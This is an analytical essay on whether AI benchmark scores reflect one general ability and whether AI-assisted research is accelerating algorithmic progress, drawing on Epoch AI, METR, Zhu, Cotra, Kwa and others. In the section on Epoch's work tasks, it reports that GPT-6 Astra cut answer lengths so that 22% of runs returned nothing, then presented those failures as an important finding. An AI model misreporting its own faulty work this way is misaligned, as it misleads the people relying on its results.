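A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, for example, a model ten points above the difficulty should score 73%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that models count as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. A computer estimates both the difficulties and the capabilities from the scores, by finding the values that fit all of them best.

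The formula gives each model a single capability number, so it cannot represent a model as strong in mathematics and weak in coding. Ho and colleagues state this assumption and accept that one number cannot fully describe a model. The calculation would produce that number even if the benchmarks had nothing in common, so the existence of the index is not evidence of a general ability. Epoch AI does find that the index predicts individual benchmark scores very well, which is evidence of a general ability, but two or three numbers per model might fit the scores better.

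Scores for separate fields show differences that the overall index hides. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, led the ECI with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. Someone who used the overall ranking to choose a model for programming would therefore have picked the weaker one. It is hard to say how much weaker, because the spacing of the scale comes from the statistical model, a weakness that Lewis compares to that of IQ points.

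### How many dimensions the scores need

Principal component analysis does not fix the number of abilities in advance. It takes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This is the first component. The next is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. If every score depended on a single ability, the first component would account for all the variation except noise. Factor analysis, a similar method, sets aside variation specific to a single benchmark.

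Even random numbers produce some components, so researchers often run the same analysis on random tables of the same shape and keep only the components larger than chance would produce. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this test to models from a public leaderboard, including their results on four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied it to other collections of results.

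| Source | Data | Variation due to the largest component or factor | Number larger than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% | 1 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | 1 |
| Epoch AI | the ECI's benchmarks from 2023 onwards | about 50% | 1, and a second on the borderline |

Other researchers have found more factors. Zhu cites one analysis that found three in the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks, and another that found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks, though the second used a looser rule for deciding which factors to keep. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) covered only models that had no training beyond pretraining, and interpreted the first three components as general, reasoning and programming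 ability. The number of factors found evidently depends on the choice of models, benchmarks and rule.

The answer also depends on whether researchers analyse whole benchmarks or, as *BenchScope* (2026) did, the individual tasks within them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the first component accounted for 50.5% of the variation and matched the overall success rate almost perfectly. On BigCodeBench, another programming test, it accounted for only 16.5%, and the next component separated models built for code from general ones. Part of the difference from the table above is expected, because single-task results are noisier than totals over hundreds of tasks. But totals also hide real differences between tasks, so models can have very uneven abilities even when their totals share a strong common factor.

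Epoch AI's borderline second component gives positive weight to tests in which a model operates a computer or works through a long task, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code. It had not invested similarly in advanced mathematics, and its models did not become exceptional at it. Epoch AI regards this as a small piece of evidence that training in one field has limited effects on others.

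The large first component is similarly ambiguous. Suppose a company has two teams that never speak to each other. Every year one raises the company's translation score by ten points, and the other raises its chess score by ten. The two scores will correlate perfectly across the company's models, although neither team has helped the other. Epoch AI calls a world like this "contingent". Benchmark scores look much the same in what it calls a "deep" world, where a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated.

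In Zhu's data, a model's release date accounted for about half the variation in the largest factor. When Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark, that factor's share of the variation common to several benchmarks fell by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5% to about 60%. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points in advance and reported the result as a failure. So among models of the same age, those that do well on one benchmark still tend to do well on others. But this could be because some companies have more money and talent than others and use them in every field. Removing the trend may also remove real spillovers that built up over time.

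After the same adjustment, the four benchmarks of paid work did not form a separate factor, which is evidence against a sharp divide between academic and practical tests. Zhu then tried to predict each benchmark from the other eleven. Three factors predicted the missing scores better than one, explaining about an additional 3.7% of the variance on the four work benchmarks, and they also did better on the academic ones. One factor did better when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, though these methods were less accurate overall. A single index apparently loses a little of the information in the scores.

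### Tests that advance at different speeds

Correlations compare models with one another and reveal little about how fast each field moves. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) address this more directly for open-weight models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They estimated the best score that developers can expect to reach on a test with a given amount of pretraining compute, using about 5,000 existing results on six benchmarks and their own evaluations of more than 2,000 further models.

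For each benchmark, they drew an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of compute, placed so that about 98% of the models at any level of compute fell below it. They ignored the top 2% so that a few outliers would not set the limit. They then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. If methods had improved, more than 2% of the newer models should have scored above the old curve.

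The share below the curve stayed within two percentage points of its target on four of the six benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). The clear exception was MATH Level 5, the hardest part of a set of competition problems, where newer models kept surpassing the old limit. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, the share moved somewhat in the earliest comparison.

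If the curve has not moved at all, newer methods achieve no more with the same pretraining compute. This seems to conflict with estimates that software improves severalfold a year, but the test is not very sensitive. When the target is for 2% of models to lie above the curve, a deviation of two percentage points can mean that the share has doubled. Many models in the collection are also variants of the same base models, so a better training method used by only a few developers would hardly affect the total. Each period after the first was also only about three months long. However, the finding is harder to dismiss because models released up to March 2026 still generally fell below the old curves, with the main exceptions again in mathematics.

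Scores kept rising along a stable curve because developers used more compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable score rose from 0.15 to 0.52 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.03 to 0.94 on MATH Level 5 between the start and end of the data. These gains combine better methods with more compute, since developers can train a model of the same size on more text. They still show that mathematics advanced much further than academic knowledge.

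Much of the mathematical progress seems to come after pretraining. Models that had only been pretrained already scored close to the limit on MMLU-Pro, but far below it in mathematics and instruction-following. The limit in mathematics also rose mainly for models with the most compute, which suggests that the newer training methods depend on scale, as the transformer's advantage does. Zhang and colleagues found that three components accounted for about 95% of the variation across their six benchmarks, but only the largest component clearly rose with compute. On this evidence, extra pretraining compute mostly raises a model's general ability, and other choices determine where it is unusually strong.

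METR compared a wider range of fields with a measure called the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons for nine existing benchmarks from published scores and the time that people need for the tasks. If a model has horizon h, its chance of completing a task of length t is roughly

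1/(1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

where β measures how much harder longer tasks are. METR's software tasks have a β of about 0.6. A model with a horizon of one hour would then complete 77% of fifteen-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

In early 2025, models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, contest mathematics and programming, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. On tests of operating a computer through web pages or the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. A fiftyfold increase takes between five and six doublings, or about 23 months at four months each, so computer use was about two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks may have caused part of the gap. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of these tests, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to them.

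Self-driving had a slower growth rate, which matters more for a forecast than a lower starting level. The horizon of Tesla's system doubled about every 20 months. At that rate, a horizon grows 2.3-fold in two years, compared with 64-fold if it doubles every four months. A field that starts behind but grows at the same rate as others reaches any given level after a fixed delay, whereas a slower-growing field falls further behind every year.

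METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. However, it had to use an assumed β where only an overall score was available, many of the human times were estimates, and the self-driving figure came from a different method. In video understanding, longer videos were hardly any harder for models, so a time horizon made little sense. The benchmarks also left out most of the economy, including nursing and management. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current estimates, METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Even where the curves rise in parallel, separate investments in each field could be the reason.

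### Checkable answers

One proposed explanation for the uneven pace is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as it can in much of mathematics and coding. Checking each attempt then costs little, and the reward is seldom wrong. An expert has to judge a legal brief or a lesson plan, which is slow and expensive, and two experts may disagree.

The advance on MATH Level 5 fits this account, and so does the smaller gain on IFEval, which tests instructions a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words. But a program can mark all six benchmarks in Zhang and colleagues' study, and scores on four of them barely changed. Improvement therefore requires both answers that can be checked and a model that can sometimes find them by trying. Practice can teach a model to break a calculation into steps and look for mistakes, but it can't teach an obscure chemistry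 fact that was missing from the training data.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates tasks from many occupations on eight features that should make them suitable for reinforcement learning. The ratings mostly rise and fall together, and the first principal component accounts for 69% of their variation. The features with the largest weights are feedback (0.41), verification (0.40) and whether a simulator can reproduce the task (0.39). These weights are weak evidence that checkable answers have a special role, because eight equally weighted features would each have a weight of 0.35. The weights also describe how the ratings vary together, not how much models learned on such tasks.

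If this account is right, benchmarks overstate progress in other domains. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to improve performance on them with reinforcement learning. It adds that people may tend to build benchmarks in fields that are about to progress. Tests that rely on human judgement help correct for this.

Epoch AI built a test from its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models in October 2026 by the standards they apply to employees, with 100% meaning that Epoch AI could hand over the task. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra limited the length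 of answers so severely that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart cluttered with far too much information.

The models may have met mostly the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the work is automated. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues made the set of tasks harder by removing a basic chart-making task that Fable could usually do acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

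In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the ECI. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2. The failure of all six models is compatible with the strong correlations among benchmarks, because those concern the order of the models, and models can rank in the same order on every benchmark while all falling short of a human standard. The 17-point gap is a more serious problem for a single score, because the two models roughly tie on the ECI.

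Models' rankings can also change with the tasks tested. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from eleven professional fields, including chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, the reverse of their order on Epoch AI's tasks, although they describe Astra as poor at software engineering. Safety filters that block some questions in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment lowered both models' scores, so Astra's small lead should not be given much weight.

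### Whether skills transfer

Those who expect broad progress reply that models trained on checkable problems learn skills that are useful elsewhere. A model that learns to plan a proof, detect a contradiction and return to an earlier step may be able to do the same with a contract. On this view, developers can train reasoning easily in mathematics and code, and other fields get part of the benefit without separate training.

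Results on freelance work are consistent with this. The Remote Labor Index consists of paid projects in areas such as architecture, video, graphic design and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%. This is a sixfold increase, though from a very low level, on work that no program can check. But the newer models also had better software for using tools, and their developers may have trained them on similar projects. The increase is evidence that progress has not stagnated outside mathematics and code, but much weaker evidence that progress in one domain carries over to others.

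Developers, however, are investing heavily in training environments for particular industries, which would make little sense if practice in mathematics were enough to teach accounting. Epoch AI considers this stronger evidence for the contingent view than Claudiness is, but still not conclusive, because specialised training might carry over well to other tasks. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that they have not seen in training, and checking whether their scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models have seen, so they cannot be sure which tasks qualify.

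Even weak transfer between fields can greatly reduce the cost of broad progress for a developer who works on many fields at once. Suppose a developer works on ten fields, and a year's effort in each raises ability there by one unit. With no transfer, every field improves by one unit. If each unit also adds a tenth of a unit to each of the other nine fields, every field improves by 1.9 units for the same money. If it adds three-tenths, every field improves by 3.7 units.

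Even if skills did not transfer between fields, progress could still be broad, because large companies can afford to work on every field that customers pay for, using the same architecture and training methods. But Epoch AI points out that companies would then have to pay for every improvement on every benchmark, and that progress would stay general only while revenue and investment kept growing. If money became tight, a company would probably keep funding coding, which sells well and is easy to check, and its models' skill in less profitable fields would level off first.

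## Whether algorithmic gains feed further gains

If each field needs separate work to progress, developers will need more researchers each year unless AI systems can do part of the research. Supporters of the rival view think that AI systems already do, and that better systems therefore bring faster gains. This is a stronger claim than that gains compound. A team that makes training 1% more efficient every week compounds its gains without working faster, but with feedback the wait between gains might shrink from a week to six days and eventually to one day.

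### A model of the feedback

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, a given amount of training compute goes twice as far. Let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. In the model that forecasters usually use, more effort makes A grow faster, but every gain makes the next one harder to find:

growth rate of A = k × E × A^(−β)

Here k is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces only half the growth rate after A has doubled. (Chipmakers have had the same problem for decades and have kept raising their research effort.)

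Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. More efficient software lets those chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, so E grows in proportion to A. Putting this into the formula gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(1−β)

and each doubling of A takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before.

Forecasters usually express this through the returns to research, r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In this model r = 1/β. Rewriting the first formula as A^(β−1) dA = kE dt and integrating over time gives A^β/β = k × cumulative effort, so A grows as cumulative effort to the power 1/β. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

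| Returns to research, r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.4, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than three years. That is impossible, so the model must break down at some point. People who take the early part of that curve seriously call it a software intelligence explosion. At r = 0.7, efficiency has no ceiling, unlike in Chollet's model, but its growth keeps slowing even though the AI workforce keeps growing.

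Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, according to Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, and they are too uncertain to rule out either outcome. The common method, given in Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. For example, if research inputs double every year and efficiency triples, r is log 3/log 2, or about 1.6. But the 2024 estimate behind that tripling has an interval of roughly 1.5- to 64-fold a year, which puts r between about 0.6 and 6.

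Anson Ho thinks that a software growth rate of threefold a year is too low. He prefers tenfold, which he writes should raise the estimates of r several-fold. Davidson's formula gives an increase of only about twofold (log 10/log 3 is 2.1), but that would still raise many estimates from below 1 to above 1. Ho also thinks that these estimates count gains from larger training runs as the work of researchers. Correcting for this would lower r.

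### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Because r is hard to estimate from past trends, it makes sense to look inside a company for signs that research is already speeding up. METR did this at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with a team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff. It reviewed training compute, staffing, employee surveys and the benchmark scores of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models. It accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

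METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and METR had the right to disclose the removal. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. Readers can therefore examine the published curve but not most of METR's reasons for its view of the cause.

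That curve shows Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It also warned that models over-fitted to benchmarks, or unusually slow progress at Anthropic in the earlier period, could have exaggerated the acceleration.

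METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other causes were more important in late 2025. It had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone raises the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same figure. If AI's share is below half, as Tadepalli argues, AI alone raises the pace to less than 1.45 times the old one.

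Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI was accelerating its work had been rising too. In April 2026 the company described the speed-up as well short of a sustained doubling. By late September it put the figure at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

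The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, with the same rate before and after. A bigger model can produce such a jump without faster research. The unreleased models count against this reading, because they continue the steeper climb. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's data and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. The lasting acceleration would then be smaller than 1.9, because the jump accounts for some of the rise.

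Forecasters who already expected feedback did not expect this much so soon. Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had run their own model of AI progress. Even in its most aggressive version, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 was less than 4%. They concluded that the model had been too slow and moved their forecasts earlier. That is reasonable, but such a surprising result is also a reason to check the measurement more closely, which most outsiders cannot do.

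### From doubled progress to tenfold research labour

Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the productivity of researchers, and Cotra worked out roughly how much more. On a logarithmic scale, growth in training compute and growth in compute multipliers add up to the growth in effective compute. Suppose that multipliers normally supply a share *s* of total growth, that compute keeps growing at its old rate, and that the total pace doubles. The multipliers then have to supply the whole increase as well as their old share, so they must grow

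(s + 1)/s

times as fast as before. If *s* is one half, that is 3 times, and if *s* is two-thirds it is 2.5 times. Cotra gives the same range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 to allow for doubts about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute are about equally important for finding multipliers, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. If compute stays fixed, finding multipliers 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

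The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster. Keeping up the new pace for months then takes more and more labour, but the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold the pace steady. Cotra concludes that the speed-up in labour may now be about tenfold, though substantially more or less is plausible.

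Tenfold here means that every researcher does everything ten times as fast, as if ten days passed inside the company for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, since they would get in each other's way and many tasks can't start until other tasks are finished.

The result is very sensitive to how much of the acceleration AI has caused. The next table repeats the first two steps, with multipliers normally supplying half of all growth:

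| Pace of progress with AI's help | Rate of finding multipliers | Research labour, before allowing for harder ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3× | 9× |
| 1.7× | 2.4× | 5.8× |
| 1.45× | 1.9× | 3.6× |
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× |

If METR's curve is right but AI deserves only half the credit, the initial labour speed-up should therefore be under fourfold. Cotra's calculation also assumes that the capability index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, which nobody has shown for the newest models.

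Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about twelvefold, close to the calculated tenfold. The figure comes from informal polls on the company's internal messaging system, which METR gave little weight because people had answered without much thought. Self-reports were wrong in METR's early 2025 experiment, where programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had slowed them down by about 20%. In May, a METR (2026) survey found that respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by 3 times. METR expects speed to overstate value because people often use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

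Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, made an estimate that does not depend on opinions. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on coding, and AI helps with nothing else, Kwa (2026) puts the total speed-up in their work at

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The estimate stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, because two effects nearly cancel out. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time to other work, so an eightfold rise in code implies enormous help with coding. If it is a good substitute, they spend more of their day coding, and the same rise implies less help per hour.

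Kwa doubts the code figures put into the formula more than the formula itself. AI may write longer code for the same task, and researchers now generate a lot of code that is barely useful. If code had become 1.8 times as long for the same task and AI helped less with the most important parts, the speed-up would be a factor of about 2. Kwa's central estimate is roughly 2.5.

That was in July, and Anthropic's code output had been growing quickly, from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times early in 2026. AI also helps with work other than coding. Even so, tenfold is far above 2.5. On Kwa's formula, a tenfold speed-up would take, for example, 25 times as much code and 4 times as much of everything else. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the labour speed-up much as Cotra does, and describes even a fourfold figure as very unlikely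 in the spring. Either the speed-up grew very fast over the summer, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR believes.

### Reinforcement learning as the cause

Soon after METR's assessment appeared, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a simpler cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that dates from 2024. Progress on the public capability index had already sped up about twofold in 2024, when developers turned to reinforcement learning. Looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist found that this speed-up came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's showed no break that year. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up in late 2025, also about twofold, and the change is visible in the public data without any internal models.

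Nostalgebraist argues that if AI research assistants had caused a new acceleration on top of the earlier one, the frontier should now be advancing at four times its original pace. Instead, each company has sped up once, at different times. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because the agents were not good enough then. Anthropic's acceleration may therefore have come from the same switch to reinforcement learning, made about a year later.

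Some of METR's results fit this account. The estimated acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models, as expected if Anthropic was partly catching up with a change that others had already made. METR also said that Anthropic's slow growth before the break may have led it to overestimate the acceleration, and thought that causes other than AI had contributed to the gains of late 2025.

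The timing does not fit easily with an explanation based on AI assistance. Putting Anthropic's code output into Kwa's formula gives labour speed-ups of 1.6 in late 2025, 2.4 in early 2026 and 2.8 in the spring. With the exponent of 0.55 that Greenblatt proposes for labour, research as a whole would have gone 1.3, 1.6 and then 1.8 times as fast. Such feedback should bend the curve upwards gradually and with some delay, because researchers must find an improvement and train a model with it before scores can rise. METR's curve instead has a single break in October 2025. That break is compatible with gradual feedback if reinforcement learning, or something else, started the acceleration and AI assistance took over as the first cause faded. METR's account resembles this, but it requires the second effect to have grown at about the same time and rate as the first faded.

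However, METR saw detailed data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, while nostalgebraist had only sparse and noisy public scores. Anthropic could do a lot to settle the question by releasing the evidence it removed. Without that evidence, the pace of progress in 2027 should help distinguish the two explanations, because a switch to a better training method raises the pace only once, whereas strong feedback should keep raising it.

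Even without feedback, the new pace would have large consequences if it lasted. Lifland and colleagues tried to forecast when a company would rather give up all its human researchers than its AI ones. A straight-line extrapolation of the recent trend, with no further acceleration, put that point before the end of 2027. Nostalgebraist's objection weakens the claim that progress feeds on itself but does not show that progress will slow.

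### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's data on pretraining seem to show a much bigger acceleration. In November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on the company's held-out code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the series, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before the break and 0.156 per year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

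GPT-4's loss of 0.91 means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of e^(−0.91), or about 40%. A later model reached a loss of about 0.76, or 47%. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI associates that loss with the start of groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

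The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered loss by 0.08, more than three years' worth at the average rate of 0.022 a year. OpenAI's loss then hardly changed for nearly three years. The first line averages the early drop and this long plateau, so the ratio of seven depends partly on how flat the plateau was.

The chart also doesn't show how much efficiency improved. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data but wanted the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. The floor of the scaling law is also unknown. Suppose that the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as C^(−0.05), where C is effective compute. Reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 then takes about 37 times as much effective compute if the floor is zero, and about 9,000 times as much if it is 0.5. The exponent and both floors are invented, but they illustrate how the same curve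 could reflect a modest improvement or an enormous one.

The most developed alternative to the AI feedback explanation is in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). gw writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model known as Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud arrived around March 2026, at the break in the curve. Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra seem to be about five or six months apart, and outsiders think a very large training run takes three or four. That leaves enough time for OpenAI to fix its pretraining problems, apply the improvements its researchers had already found, and then use the computing power it had built up in the meantime for one or more larger runs. gw considers this the explanation that others must improve on, but does not claim that it is definitely what happened.

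This explanation does not require algorithmic gains to feed further gains. If a company makes steady discoveries for two years but cannot use them in a large model until the end, its published losses will stay flat and then drop steeply, though the average rate over the whole period might be ordinary. Loss fell from GPT-4's 0.91 in early 2023 to about 0.76 in 2026, or about 0.04 a year over roughly three and a half years. That is twice the rate on the first line and about a quarter of the rate on the second.

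Some of the shape may also come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility, and Mowshowitz, who doubts it, notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern about tokenizers. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and if its chart does not correct for this, the losses before and after are not comparable. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the new ones were 5% longer on average, a model with a loss of 0.87 under the old tokenizer would have a loss of about 0.91 under the new one. The plateau could therefore hide real progress, but a single switch in 2024 can't explain the fall in 2026.

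Anthropic published its own loss curve in December, when Kaplan presented it alongside OpenAI's. Loss falls over time at both companies, but the levels are not comparable, and a falling curve would be expected under both the sceptical view and its rival. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Pretraining loss can miss much of the progress in a model's capabilities. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 points a year on the company's index. At that pace, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about nine months of progress.

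Conversely, a postponed scale-up can lower loss while research continues at its usual speed. OpenAI's loss curve and Anthropic's capability index therefore do little to confirm each other. They cover different companies and different stages of training, their trends broke about four months apart, and each break can plausibly be explained without feedback. Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of new pretraining methods, possibly as early as 2027, so even at OpenAI the strongest feedback may be yet to come.

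### When computing power stays fixed

In the simple model of feedback, AI researchers can multiply on a fixed stock of chips, and those chips are used only to run them. In practice, experiments also need chips, as do the large training runs that the best methods often require.

Greenblatt's formula for research effort raises labour to the power of 0.55 and experimental compute to the power of 0.45. Under this formula, if AI labour grows in proportion to efficiency, A, and compute stays fixed, effort grows only as A^0.55. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(0.55−β), so growth accelerates only if β is below 0.55, or r is above 1.8. With r at 1.4, this reasonable assumption about experiments would make each doubling take about 1.12 times as long as the last instead of 0.82 times, so progress would slow down instead of speeding up. Better software would offset part of this by reducing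 the compute that small experiments need, but researchers still have to test many ideas at large scale to know whether they work.

Labour is not yet growing in proportion to software efficiency either. METR found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own. As long as people have to do some of the work, their speed limits how fast the feedback loop can run, which is close to Chollet's point about bottlenecks.

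Scale-dependent improvements, which save more compute in larger training runs, create a different problem. Davidson's example is a mixture-of-experts design that is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. (Davidson made up these numbers and all those that follow.) If a company discovers the design while its training runs are small and then builds much larger ones, it will record a fourfold gain, much of which came from the extra compute. An AI that has to work with a fixed stock of chips would not get that part of the gain. Estimates of r from a period of rapid scaling are therefore too high for predicting what would happen without that scaling.

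Davidson accepts this but thinks the effect is small, because of how companies probably measure progress. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It estimates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so it records a gain of 10²⁶/(3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, it should train a smaller model with the 2026 methods, using 10²⁵ operations, and estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

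On a logarithmic scale, 2.5-fold is 76% of 3.3-fold, so an estimate of r based on the company's figure is too high by about a third. Correcting for this would lower an estimate of 1.4 to about 1.07, just above the threshold, and an estimate of 1.2 to below it. The correction hardly matters if r is 3, but it could push r below the threshold if r is close to 1, as the published estimates suggest. Davidson expects the true correction to be smaller, because companies probably compare methods every few months, and training compute grows less in a few months than in a year.

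This defence works only for companies that keep updating their baseline. Many published estimates of software progress cover about ten years and start partly from LSTMs, so they include the transformer's growing advantage. Anson Ho is referring to these estimates when he says that estimates of r may be drastically too high. His conclusion is compatible with Davidson's because they concern different measurements, but only Ho's applies to the numbers that outsiders have.

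With compute fixed, an explosion would need better data or new ideas that work well at the current scale. Ho suspects that such ideas are hard to find, since researchers already had good reason to look for them. After studying the evidence, he thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, but he still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year at about 15%.

Davidson wants AI companies to publish how their newest methods perform at last year's scale, so that outsiders can make the correction themselves. Running the methods at that smaller scale takes only a fraction of the compute the companies have already used at the larger one.

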